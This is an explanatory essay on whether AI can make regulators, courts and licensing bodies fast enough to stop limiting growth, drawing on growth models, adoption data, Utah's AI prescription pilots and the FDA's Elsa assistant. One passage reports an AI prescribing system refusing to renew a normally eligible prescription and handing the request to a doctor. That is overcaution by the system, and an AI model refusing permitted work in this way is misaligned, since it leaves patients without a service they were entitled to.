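# Will AI make regulators, courts and procurement fast enough to stop limiting growth?

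## Why slow institutions could limit growth from AI

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth, and much of the disagreement is about institutions. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to raise US growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because government, hospitals and universities will adopt it slowly and the rest of the economy depends on them. Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that AI able to do every human job would bring explosive growth, about ten times faster than in recent decades. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can), he says that many people who raise objections like Cowen's grant that AI can do every job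 but then assume that some jobs, such as management or marketing, still need people. The same reasoning applies to deciding on permit applications, which is also a human job.

An institution can be slow because it completes few decisions in a given period (its throughput) or because each case takes a long time from filing to final decision, including waiting (its decision time). Suppose an agency decides 100 applications a year, each two years after filing. If applications double and throughput stays at 100, the backlog of undecided cases grows by 100 every year, and decision time grows with it. The fixed throughput caps the gains from AI. Now suppose an agency can handle any number of cases but needs two years for each, say because the law requires a two-year trial. Doubling the applications then doubles the approvals two years later, so the gains from AI are postponed but not capped.

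### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starts from cost disease (also called the Baumol effect), the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of spending. Sectors with fast growth take up a falling share, as farming did. It became vastly more productive, food became cheap, and households now spend so little on food that further gains in farming barely raise total output. Cowen expects the same to happen to whatever AI makes cheap.

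In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview from a 2024 conference, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more. Cowen guessed that slow sectors make up about half of the US economy, with government consumption at 18%, health care at almost 20%, education at 6% or 7%, and nonprofits on top. These categories overlap, since a nonprofit hospital counts as both health care and a nonprofit. Cowen said that replacing organisations that fail to use AI will take perhaps 30 years.

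A slow half of the economy is not enough by itself to bring growth down to 2.5%. If that half kept growing at 2% and the other half grew at 20%, the total would at first grow at 11%. The rest of the drop has to come from cost disease, which shrinks the fast half's share of spending as its products get cheaper. If AI adds nothing in the slow sectors, Cowen's half a point overall means about one extra point a year in all the others, including software. That is a small gain, which suggests that the argument depends as much on human limits inside the fast sectors as on the slow sectors.

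Cowen argues that slow institutions could limit growth from AI. If AI multiplies the number of good drug ideas by ten, he writes, the limit becomes the rate at which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, approves drugs. He gave Patel an example about the time each drug takes: one that might have taken 20 years arrives in 10, but it still has to go through clinical trials and regulation. He also uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of a whole team. Once AI does most of a job well, the worst performer is the human colleague, and improving the AI further adds little.

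Cowen calls the half point "very much a guess". He told Patel that over 30 to 40 years it would transform the world. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would leave income about 16% higher after 30 years and 22% higher after 40, which falls short of a transformation. The rest would have to come from things that growth statistics capture badly, such as a cure for a previously incurable disease.

Patel objected that cost disease works through scarce labour: a barber's pay rises because the barber could work somewhere more productive, and that pressure disappears if AI can give every barbershop a thousand extra workers. Cowen replied that the mechanism is more general. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more. The reply is convincing where the other inputs differ in kind from intelligence, as energy and clinical trials do. It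 is weaker for paperwork, which is mostly reading, reasoning and writing. Patel predicted that AIs will "write the best report the FDA has ever seen". A better report helps the applicant, but the FDA will review few more applications unless its officials have AI as well.

China grew by about 10% a year for decades, but Cowen pointed out that it started from an income of about $200 per person. Catching up means copying technology from elsewhere, so China is weak evidence of how fast a rich country can test and license new technology. It is better evidence that a country can build quickly when its government allows it.

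Cowen had more trouble with an objection based on his own allies' views. People in "progress studies", a movement that looks for ways to speed up scientific and economic progress, hold that better rules and better-run institutions would raise growth quickly. Patel asked how that could be true if billions of extra capable minds would hardly matter. Cowen cited diminishing returns to most inputs and again named regulation and energy as constraints. But if slow institutions are the main constraint on growth, anything that loosens it would raise growth substantially, including AI used inside those institutions.

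Cowen's estimate had not changed by 2026, although the models had improved a great deal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a May keynote in which Cowen described 40% to 50% of US GDP as "very slow to adjust" and forecast growth of 2.5%, against the 20% or 40% that some in Silicon Valley claim. In Sana's *Tyler Cowen*, a podcast interview with the software founder Joel Hellermark, Cowen said he would change his mind if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they can to integrate AI, which he considers logically possible but highly unlikely. He based the size of the effect on the years 1995 to 1998, when information technology added about half a point to US productivity growth. That precedent shows that half a point is possible, but it doesn't explain why a much stronger technology would add no more. Cowen's answer is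 that human adoption sets the pace, however good the AI is. He does not doubt the technology itself, and wrote in The Free Press in August 2026 that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

Other economists who doubt explosive growth give much higher figures than Cowen. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. The AI company Anthropic has published three scenarios, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, which appear in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Cowen's figure is close to the lowest, which Anthropic labels "modest".

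### The arithmetic of a slow step

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is that part's share of the original time and s is the factor by which it speeds up. Take an invented drug project that lasts ten years, one of which is regulatory review. If review becomes instant, p is 0.1 and s is infinite. The project takes nine years instead of ten, which makes it only 1.11 times faster. On those numbers slow review is a minor nuisance. It becomes a serious one when AI shortens the other nine years:

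| Years of research and trials | Years of review | Total years | Speed-up from making review instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.11 |

In the last row research and trials run ten times faster, yet the project as a whole runs only 5.3 times faster, and review takes up more than half of it. However quick the rest becomes, the project can never run more than ten times faster while review takes a year. (A tenfold cut in trials is itself doubtful, since many of them have to wait for patients to get better or worse.)

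Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes. It leaves out a response that is open to a whole economy, which is to move people and machines to the step that is holding things up. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, include that response in a small model. Output Y depends on a continuous range of tasks:

Y = A × (∫ Iᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

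A is productivity, Iᵢ is the input to task i, and the inputs add up to a fixed total I. The parameter ρ describes how well one task can substitute for another. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so ρ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

Before automation, output is highest when inputs are spread evenly across tasks, and it equals A × I. If machines then do every task except a share f, in unlimited quantity, the automated tasks drop out of the sum, because an unlimited input raised to a negative power is zero. All the original inputs move to the remaining tasks, which get I/f each. The sum becomes f × (I/f)^ρ, so output rises from A × I to A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If a tenth of tasks can't be automated (f = 0.1) and ρ = −1, the exponent is −2 and output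 rises 100-fold.

This result depends heavily on workers moving to the slow tasks. If nobody can move and those tasks keep the inputs they had before, the sum is f × I^ρ, the gain is f^(1/ρ), and output rises only 10-fold with the same numbers. The gain is smaller by a factor of 1/f, or ten, because the whole workforce is not concentrated on a tenth of the tasks. Between these extremes, output rises in proportion to the capacity of the slow tasks.

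The central question is therefore whether a society can add capacity at the slow step. Managers in a private firm can reassign people, but an agency's headcount depends on a budget set by a legislature, and accountants displaced by AI do not automatically become patent examiners. AI could supply the capacity instead, if the law allows it. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a rule against using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision, which would create an artificial bottleneck. In such cases, f measures both what machines cannot do and what legislators have reserved for people.

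Both multiples are one-off rises in the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long they take. Spread over a century, a 100-fold rise is 4.7% a year and a 10-fold rise is 2.3%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible and that nobody has good information on f. They also note that unlimited input is a generous assumption, because if AI raises the input to each task only tenfold, output cannot rise more than tenfold even with full automation. They still think regulation of AI is unlikely to block explosive growth, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

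Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, reaches more cautious conclusions with the same kind of model. He calls the tasks that limit growth "weak links" because output depends on them and doing more of other tasks can't make up for them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer inverts it instantly.

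Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ at 0.3, which is a ρ of about −2.3. With that value and f = 0.1, the 100-fold gain shrinks to 27-fold and the 10-fold gain to 2.7-fold, so much of the dispute is about the value of ρ. Based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, Erdil and Besiroglu think values of ρ below −2 are probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at half of all paid labour, or about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%, assuming nothing changes in the other two-thirds.

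Jones and Tonetti's full model projects growth over time. Machines improve faster than people, so a task begins to improve faster once machines take it over, and the extra output funds research that automates more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of the US private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but in the model it means that growth accelerates without bound. This happens only if every essential task is eventually automated. If a few per cent of tasks stay with people for good, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that are hard to automate include calming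 a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom, but not paperwork.

These figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call heroic. They estimate that, across private business, machines improve at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. Halving the automation rate they got from ChatGPT's answers cuts that estimate to at least 0.1 points.

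Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to a different assumption in the model, that a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Inventors in the model therefore cannot target the tasks that hold back the rest, but Coey expects them to have strong incentives to do so. The criticism looks right for a bottleneck inside a firm, where whoever removes it keeps the profit. It is less clearly right for a licensing office, because applicants gain from a faster decision and the office earns nothing from it.

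Jones allows that slow growth could give way to growth above 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. This is in the journal version of the essay, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu carries in translation as Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*. According to a note there, Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and the company made contact after the article had reached the proof stage.

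### How long adoption takes

A task that AI can already do stays slow until somebody reorganises the work around it. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's invention and its productive use across the economy, and electricity is the standard example. The American Enterprise Institute essay *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* dates the start of electrification to the 1890s, its overtaking of steam to around 1920, and the end of the transition to the 1940s. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants around small motors at each machine. Cowen puts the lag for electricity at up to forty years and expects AI to spread faster.

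Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have built a general account of AI from this history. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption begins with individuals who make simple apps for themselves and ends with wider adaptation, and each stage moves at its own speed. The pair's essay, on which the slides are based, cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

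The usual reply is that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. Hellermark suggested to Cowen in an interview that perhaps half of all knowledge workers had started using it within two or three years. The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss also supports this reply, since personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive, while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and that the comparison ignores hours of use. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the comparison with computers altogether and thinks AI is closer to social media, search and the smartphone, which all took off within years. But she grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. She attributes slow adoption to institutions rather than to AI, but the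 institutions are what matter for forecasting growth.

The AI adoption figures published in 2026 differ because each survey counts something different. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, finds that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. According to the summary in State of AI's *The Government's AI Adoption Numbers*, the same note reports that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025. The share of the labour force working at a firm that has adopted AI in some form is 78%, far above the share of firms, because large employers adopt first and most firms are small. All three figures count use, and a company with only a few chatbot accounts can qualify as an adopter.

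There is less evidence on how deeply firms use AI, and it is less favorable. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of US executives, describes adoption as "already widespread but shallow". Measured productivity gains are smaller than the executives perceive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that relies mostly on analysis from June, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It judges AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and attributes the recent pickup in US productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

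Cowen plausibly explains some of the missing gains. An employee who used to spend four hours on a memo now finishes it in ten minutes with an AI model and keeps the rest of the time as leisure. In a permit office, the same saving would shorten the queue only if a manager gave that employee more applications to process.

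## How AI could speed institutions up or get around them

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects AI to serve as "unlimited cheap lawyers" who get applicants through horrible paperwork, as bureaucrats, and as advisers to politicians and voters.

### Cheap lawyers, officials and advisers

AI lawyers working for applicants would reduce the number of applications sent back for corrections, but only AI officials would directly increase how fast an agency processes them. To use AI officials, the agency has to buy them, give them access to its files and have legal authority to rely on their work.

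Shulman's most detailed example, in part two of the 80,000 Hours interview, is how trustworthy AI advisers would have changed the response to the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and Operation Warp Speed paid for mass production before the tests had finished. Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending ten times as much. An AI adviser, he says, would have told Trump that the timetable was too slow and that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could bring distribution forward by months. It would also have warned of likely delays to those trials, such as quibbles over which version of the virus to use, or commissions that "go home for the weekend" instead of deciding three days earlier. For each delay it would have suggested a remedy, such as replacing a particular official or cancelling a rule.

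Advice like this is most useful to a leader who wants speed but has too few trusted experts to follow a project through every office. Bureaucrats tend to avoid decisions that could get them blamed, and the advice also gives them a defence if the vaccine fails, because they followed a respected public forecast.

But a commission that goes home on Friday needs someone with the authority to call it back, not more analysis. Legislators often deliberately make regulators independent of the president so that a politician facing an election cannot rush a drug through. The mRNA vaccines were approved quickly without AI advisers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could achieve, that approval took nine months and arguably should have taken about two. Political will accounted for much of that speed, and AI advisers can strengthen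 it only indirectly, by showing leaders how delay hurts them.

The interview's host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Trump's opponents would have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong side, and that AI could help them blame the right one. He thinks the effect could be enormous even if only 5% of voters took such advice seriously. But he admits that getting people to trust an AI on politics is a problem. Anyone deciding how to regulate OpenAI, for example, has reason to doubt ChatGPT if its answer favours OpenAI. He suggests that leaders use AI that their allies have built or audited. That may satisfy a president, but a regulator also has to persuade both parties and the losing applicant.

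### Signing off on what the AI decided

Where the law requires a person to make a decision, Shulman expects that person to "rubber stamp" what the AI proposes, as chief executives and politicians already do when they sign memos their subordinates wrote. If the requirement still costs a lot, he expects pressure to repeal it.

Suppose an official needs ten hours to decide a case. If AI prepares the file and the official spends an hour checking it, throughput can rise tenfold. Cutting the check to one minute can raise throughput 600-fold, but most of the extra speed then comes from skipping the review that the law was meant to guarantee.

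If an official signs a decision without reviewing it, an applicant can still sue that official or a minister can dismiss them. But this protects people less than the comparison with memos suggests, because a single AI model may make the same mistake in every case it handles, while a department's many memo writers make different mistakes. Officials who are liable for decisions they had no time to read also have good reason to start reading them again, which would slow decisions down.

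Utah is testing a more explicit arrangement, in which the doctor's role shrinks in stages. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne, limited to topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. A physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note.

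When reviewers check only a 10% sample, the same hours of review cover ten times as many renewals. The review can show that the system is faulty, but it no longer protects each patient from a bad prescription.

The early stages are more likely to reveal common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 100, the chance that 100 reviewed prescriptions contain none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After 500 reviews, it is below 1%. For a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, 500 reviews still have a 61% chance of containing no example, even if doctors recognise every mistake they see. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but the state would need a much longer period of full review for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. An agency that licenses 20 power stations a year would need 25 years to review even 500 cases.

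AI shortens the doctors' queue only by the cases it handles itself, and it sends some back to people. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Doctronic's system to renew a normally eligible prescription, it refused and passed the reporter to a doctor by video.

Utah could run these pilots because its AI office is part of the state's Department of Commerce, which decides who may do what in medicine. The office's director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". Few regulators can waive their own licensing rules by agreement with one company.

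### Competition between places

Shulman mainly argues that only some places need to be as willing as Utah. A government that permits fast construction could make enormous profits and perhaps gain military dominance, which would put pressure on other governments. He points out that Dubai and cities in China were built very quickly. He thinks that if the United States blocked the construction needed for incomes of a million dollars a person, the United Arab Emirates would still go ahead for the chance to multiply its own income by 100.

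Moving to a permissive country works best for production that can relocate, such as robot factories and chip plants. It works less well for much of Cowen's slow half of the economy, because people mostly use hospitals, schools and government offices near where they live. A drug developed in Dubai still needs FDA approval before American pharmacies can sell it. Explosive growth could therefore begin in a permissive country while American patients wait as long as they do now for new drugs.

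One of Shulman's own examples shows how long a place can resist reform. He says legal limits on building in New York and San Francisco push housing prices to several times the cost of construction. The reward for relaxing those limits is already large, and other cities have looser rules. But existing homeowners vote in local elections, and the people who would move in if homes were cheaper do not. Shulman is counting on a much larger reward than cheaper housing, and a hundredfold rise in income in a neighboring jurisdiction would be harder to ignore.

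Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, and they cite a historical example. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government gave up the restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Regulators have restrained nuclear energy more successfully, but AI offers far more wealth, and also military power. As training gets cheaper, governments would need more and more surveillance to enforce a limit.

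This is a good argument about rules against building or using AI, which fail if one important country refuses to join. Slow institutions are a different problem, because a planning office delays projects in its own district whatever other countries do, and developers there can't use a building permit from abroad instead. Nuclear energy is the better comparison for permits and licences. Amodei lists it, with supersonic flight, among technologies that worked but had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears.

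Shulman concedes that some production steps could limit growth if adding resources doesn't speed them up. Pregnancy is one example, and he puts the ceiling on human population growth at about 4% a year. A factory that depended on a slow-growing crystal would face the same kind of limit. He has found no good candidate in industry, because laboratories can run many experiments at once and replace some with simulations.

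Delays in medicine are harder to avoid, since some trials have to follow patients for years. When drugs are independent of one another, a fixed two-year trial only postpones the benefit of each. But if each drug builds on the results of the last trial, five rounds take ten years regardless of how many AI researchers are available, and moving the trials to another jurisdiction, such as Dubai, doesn't shorten them.

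### Leaving the institution behind

People can also abandon a slow institution without leaving the country. The economist Samuel Hammond develops this idea in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works. He starts from transaction costs, which are the costs of finding information, striking bargains and checking that people keep them. Governments took on many tasks because private arrangements had transaction costs that were too high, so a technology that changes these costs should also change what governments do. He cites a study that found the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. AI could strengthen government in the same way. Hammond expects private organisations to gain more, because they adopt AI faster and constitutional limits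 on surveillance do not bind them.

Hammond cites Uber as a precedent. Cities used to regulate taxis through licences, and ride-hailing companies replaced much of that with ratings and tracking, without taxi regulators having to become faster. In New York, he writes, the share of trips by taxi fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years.

In the third Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond describes a scenario in which the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s new drugs pile up at the FDA, and patients turn to grey markets and to state "right to try" laws that bypass approval. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private arbitration, where an AI judge can rule in an afternoon. Later in the decade economic growth passes 5%, twice Cowen's forecast, but nursing, education and policing still suffer from severe cost disease.

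Uber had advantages that most of these replacements would lack. The cars and drivers already existed, and a passenger can judge a ride within minutes. A patient who recovers after taking an untested drug cannot tell whether the drug caused the recovery, which is why regulators ask for trials. Both sides generally have to agree to private arbitration, and the winner may still need a court to collect the money. A company that wants to run a power line across other people's land has no private substitute for the state's permission.

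Hammond offers the scenario as a warning. In it, the United States has broken into small jurisdictions of very uneven quality by the 2040s, and he would much rather see governments adopt AI themselves. But that is also dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that advanced AI could produce either a despotic state with much better surveillance or an absent one that has lost its legitimacy to private rivals.

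### Reform before the rush

Amodei's position is between Cowen's and Shulman's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists factors that limit how much extra intelligence helps with a task, including the speed of the physical world, missing data and "constraints from humans", such as legal requirements for clinical trials. He expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first, but thinks it will find ways around many of them over time, for example by helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

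Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Standard statistics support him, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, although each may still need to be observed for just as long. Better drugs would therefore shorten some trials without any reform.

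In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei is more worried about the institutions. He writes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept from AI, so that a method can be used as soon as it works. For instance, AI predictions of toxicity might replace tests on several animal species, and simulated control groups might reduce the number of patients a trial has to recruit. These proposals are sensible, but they require the FDA and its European counterpart, the agencies he expects AI to overwhelm, to act first.

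Amodei wants more regulation of AI itself, including compulsory testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, partly because institutions can also be too slow to control events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Governments would then face problems such as new bioweapons and the rights of digital beings on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". Forethought argues that slow institutions can feasibly be reformed only if the reform starts before AI reaches that point.

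Shulman largely agrees about timing. He says in the 80,000 Hours interview that governments would find it hard to respond if AI capabilities doubled every month instead of every year, so a system for tracking AI chips would have to be ready years in advance. This is in some tension with his hopes for AI bureaucrats, because governments would have less need to prepare so early if AI bureaucrats could speed institutions up as soon as they arrived.

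### More filings as well as more decisions

AI also makes it easier to ask an institution for something. Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That would be fairer, but it would also lead to appeals from people who now give up.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 filings a year and decides 1,000. AI lets it decide 1,300 a year, but filings rise to 1,500. The backlog now grows by 200 cases a year, so applicants wait longer even though the office makes 300 more decisions a year than before. After five years, 1,000 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits about nine months before the office reaches the file.

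In Hammond's scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, some agencies suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks", a term for flooding a website with so many requests that it stops working. Unlike a website's owners, a permit office usually can't block the senders, because the law requires it to decide every valid application.

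## Regulators, permits and procurement

An application to a government agency usually passes through six stages: preparation, a completeness check, technical review, consultation, a decision and, if somebody objects, a legal challenge. AI could shorten most of them, but by very different amounts. Applicants and officials spend some of the time reading and writing documents, some sitting through legally required waiting periods, and the rest arguing over what the agency should allow.

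| Stage | What takes the time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Document work, once the applicant has the data | Draft the application and find gaps |
| Completeness check | Document work | Most of it |
| Technical review | Document work, then judgment about whether the evidence is good enough | Read, compare and recalculate |
| Consultation | Legal waiting periods, then disputes | Sort the comments, but not shorten the period |
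| Decision | Disputes over what to allow | Little, unless the law lets AI decide |
| Legal challenge | Court timetables and disputes | Draft arguments for both sides |

AI weakens the case for some legally required waiting periods. A comment period gives neighbours time to find out about a project, read a long document and write a reply. With AI, they could get through the document in an evening. That is a fair argument for a shorter period, but the legislature would still have to shorten it.

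### What the federal counts measure

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the lists of 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The agencies listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

The latest government-wide count, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 federal uses of AI in 2025, about five times the 2023 figure, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Published accounts put the growth since 2024 at either 69% or 105% because they use different 2024 totals. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 uses, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US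 federal government* (2026) gives 1,757. Some of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA alone accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase, since its list grew by about 2,260% to 425 uses, according to FedScoop.

Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached a pilot or full deployment. Brookings counts 445 as "high-impact", meaning that an agency bases an outcome mainly on the AI's output. These could probably raise throughput the most. More than 85% of the deployed ones lack some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires, so outsiders often cannot tell how carefully an agency has tested them.

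Like the adoption figures for firms, these totals measure use, not throughput or decision time. Checking whether anybody gets an answer sooner requires data from an agency that publishes its decision times, as the FDA does every year.

### Elsa and the FDA's deadlines

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. In May 2026 it announced a fourth version and a new platform that combines more than 40 of its data systems, so that staff can search them without uploading each document. According to *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, officials say AI does not make regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule it out for the future. They also say the agency now handles requests for government records about 85% more efficiently. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers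 use AI tools.

*FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, a note from another law firm, Fox Rothschild, reports the FDA's statement that tasks which took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes. The title overstates this, because the time is saved on individual tasks, not on the review of a whole submission. Reviewing one new drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, nearly four years of full-time work for one person, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Three working days are 24 hours, or 0.3% of that, so reviewers would have to find about 80 such tasks in every application to save a quarter of the work.

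They also have to check what Elsa produces. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that early versions sometimes invented studies or misrepresented research, and warns that correcting such errors could make reviews longer. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reports that in the tool's first week some staff found it accurate and helpful, while others got wrong answers. Average review hours rose slightly, from 7,718 to 7,849, but these three-year averages can't show Elsa's effect either way, because it had existed for only four months when the second period ended.

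Even saving many hours of work might not lead to an earlier decision. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. It then aims to finish within six months for priority drugs and ten months for the rest, for totals of about 8 and 12 months. The FDA estimates that median approval times in fiscal 2025 were 8.0 and 12.0 months. In 2016 they were 8.0 and 11.7. *US FDA Inconsistency?*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, cites an analysis in which review times for novel drugs stayed close to the deadlines throughout 2025.

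The FDA agreed on these deadlines with drug companies, whose fees help pay for reviews. It can decide sooner, but a reviewer with several files open has little reason to finish one early when another is due next week. The current deadlines apply until September 2027. If Elsa saves as much time as the FDA says, the next set could be shorter. Shorter deadlines would be much better evidence of time saved than a task that takes six minutes.

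Companies may gain more from their own AI than from the FDA's. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones at the first attempt. A company that has to resubmit must fix the problem and then wait up to two or six months for a new review, depending on the type of resubmission. AI that finds the fault before filing could therefore bring some approvals forward by half a year or more. This works only if the fault is in the documents, because redrafting doesn't help if the FDA wants another trial.

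AI may have prevented delays instead of shortening reviews. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, yet reviewers met nearly all their deadlines on the 53 novel drugs approved that year, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarised in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. But Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* reports that missed deadlines rose to 11% in the third quarter of 2025, from an average of 4%. That was the first full quarter in which staff had Elsa. Analysts linked the delays to strain inside the agency, and these figures are too coarse to separate the effect of that strain from any effect of Elsa.

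The surge in new drugs that Cowen describes has not reached the FDA either. The agency received 75 applications for entirely new drugs and biological products in fiscal 2025, the same as its average over the previous five years. Requests to approve manufacturing changes rose to a third above their average, but the increase seems to reflect additional paperwork more than additional drug discovery.

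The people who were pushing AI inside the FDA have left, including commissioner Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. Makary also tried to speed up approvals with a voucher scheme for selected drugs, which Pink Sheet said could lead to "ultra-fast, politically driven reviews". The FDA shelved the scheme in November 2026, according to *This Week*, the newsletter of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

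### One drug's timetable

Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how little of a drug's remaining journey is review. AI helped to find both the biological target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, in September 2026. The company's schedule, as Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports it, leads to approval four years later:

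| Step | Planned dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
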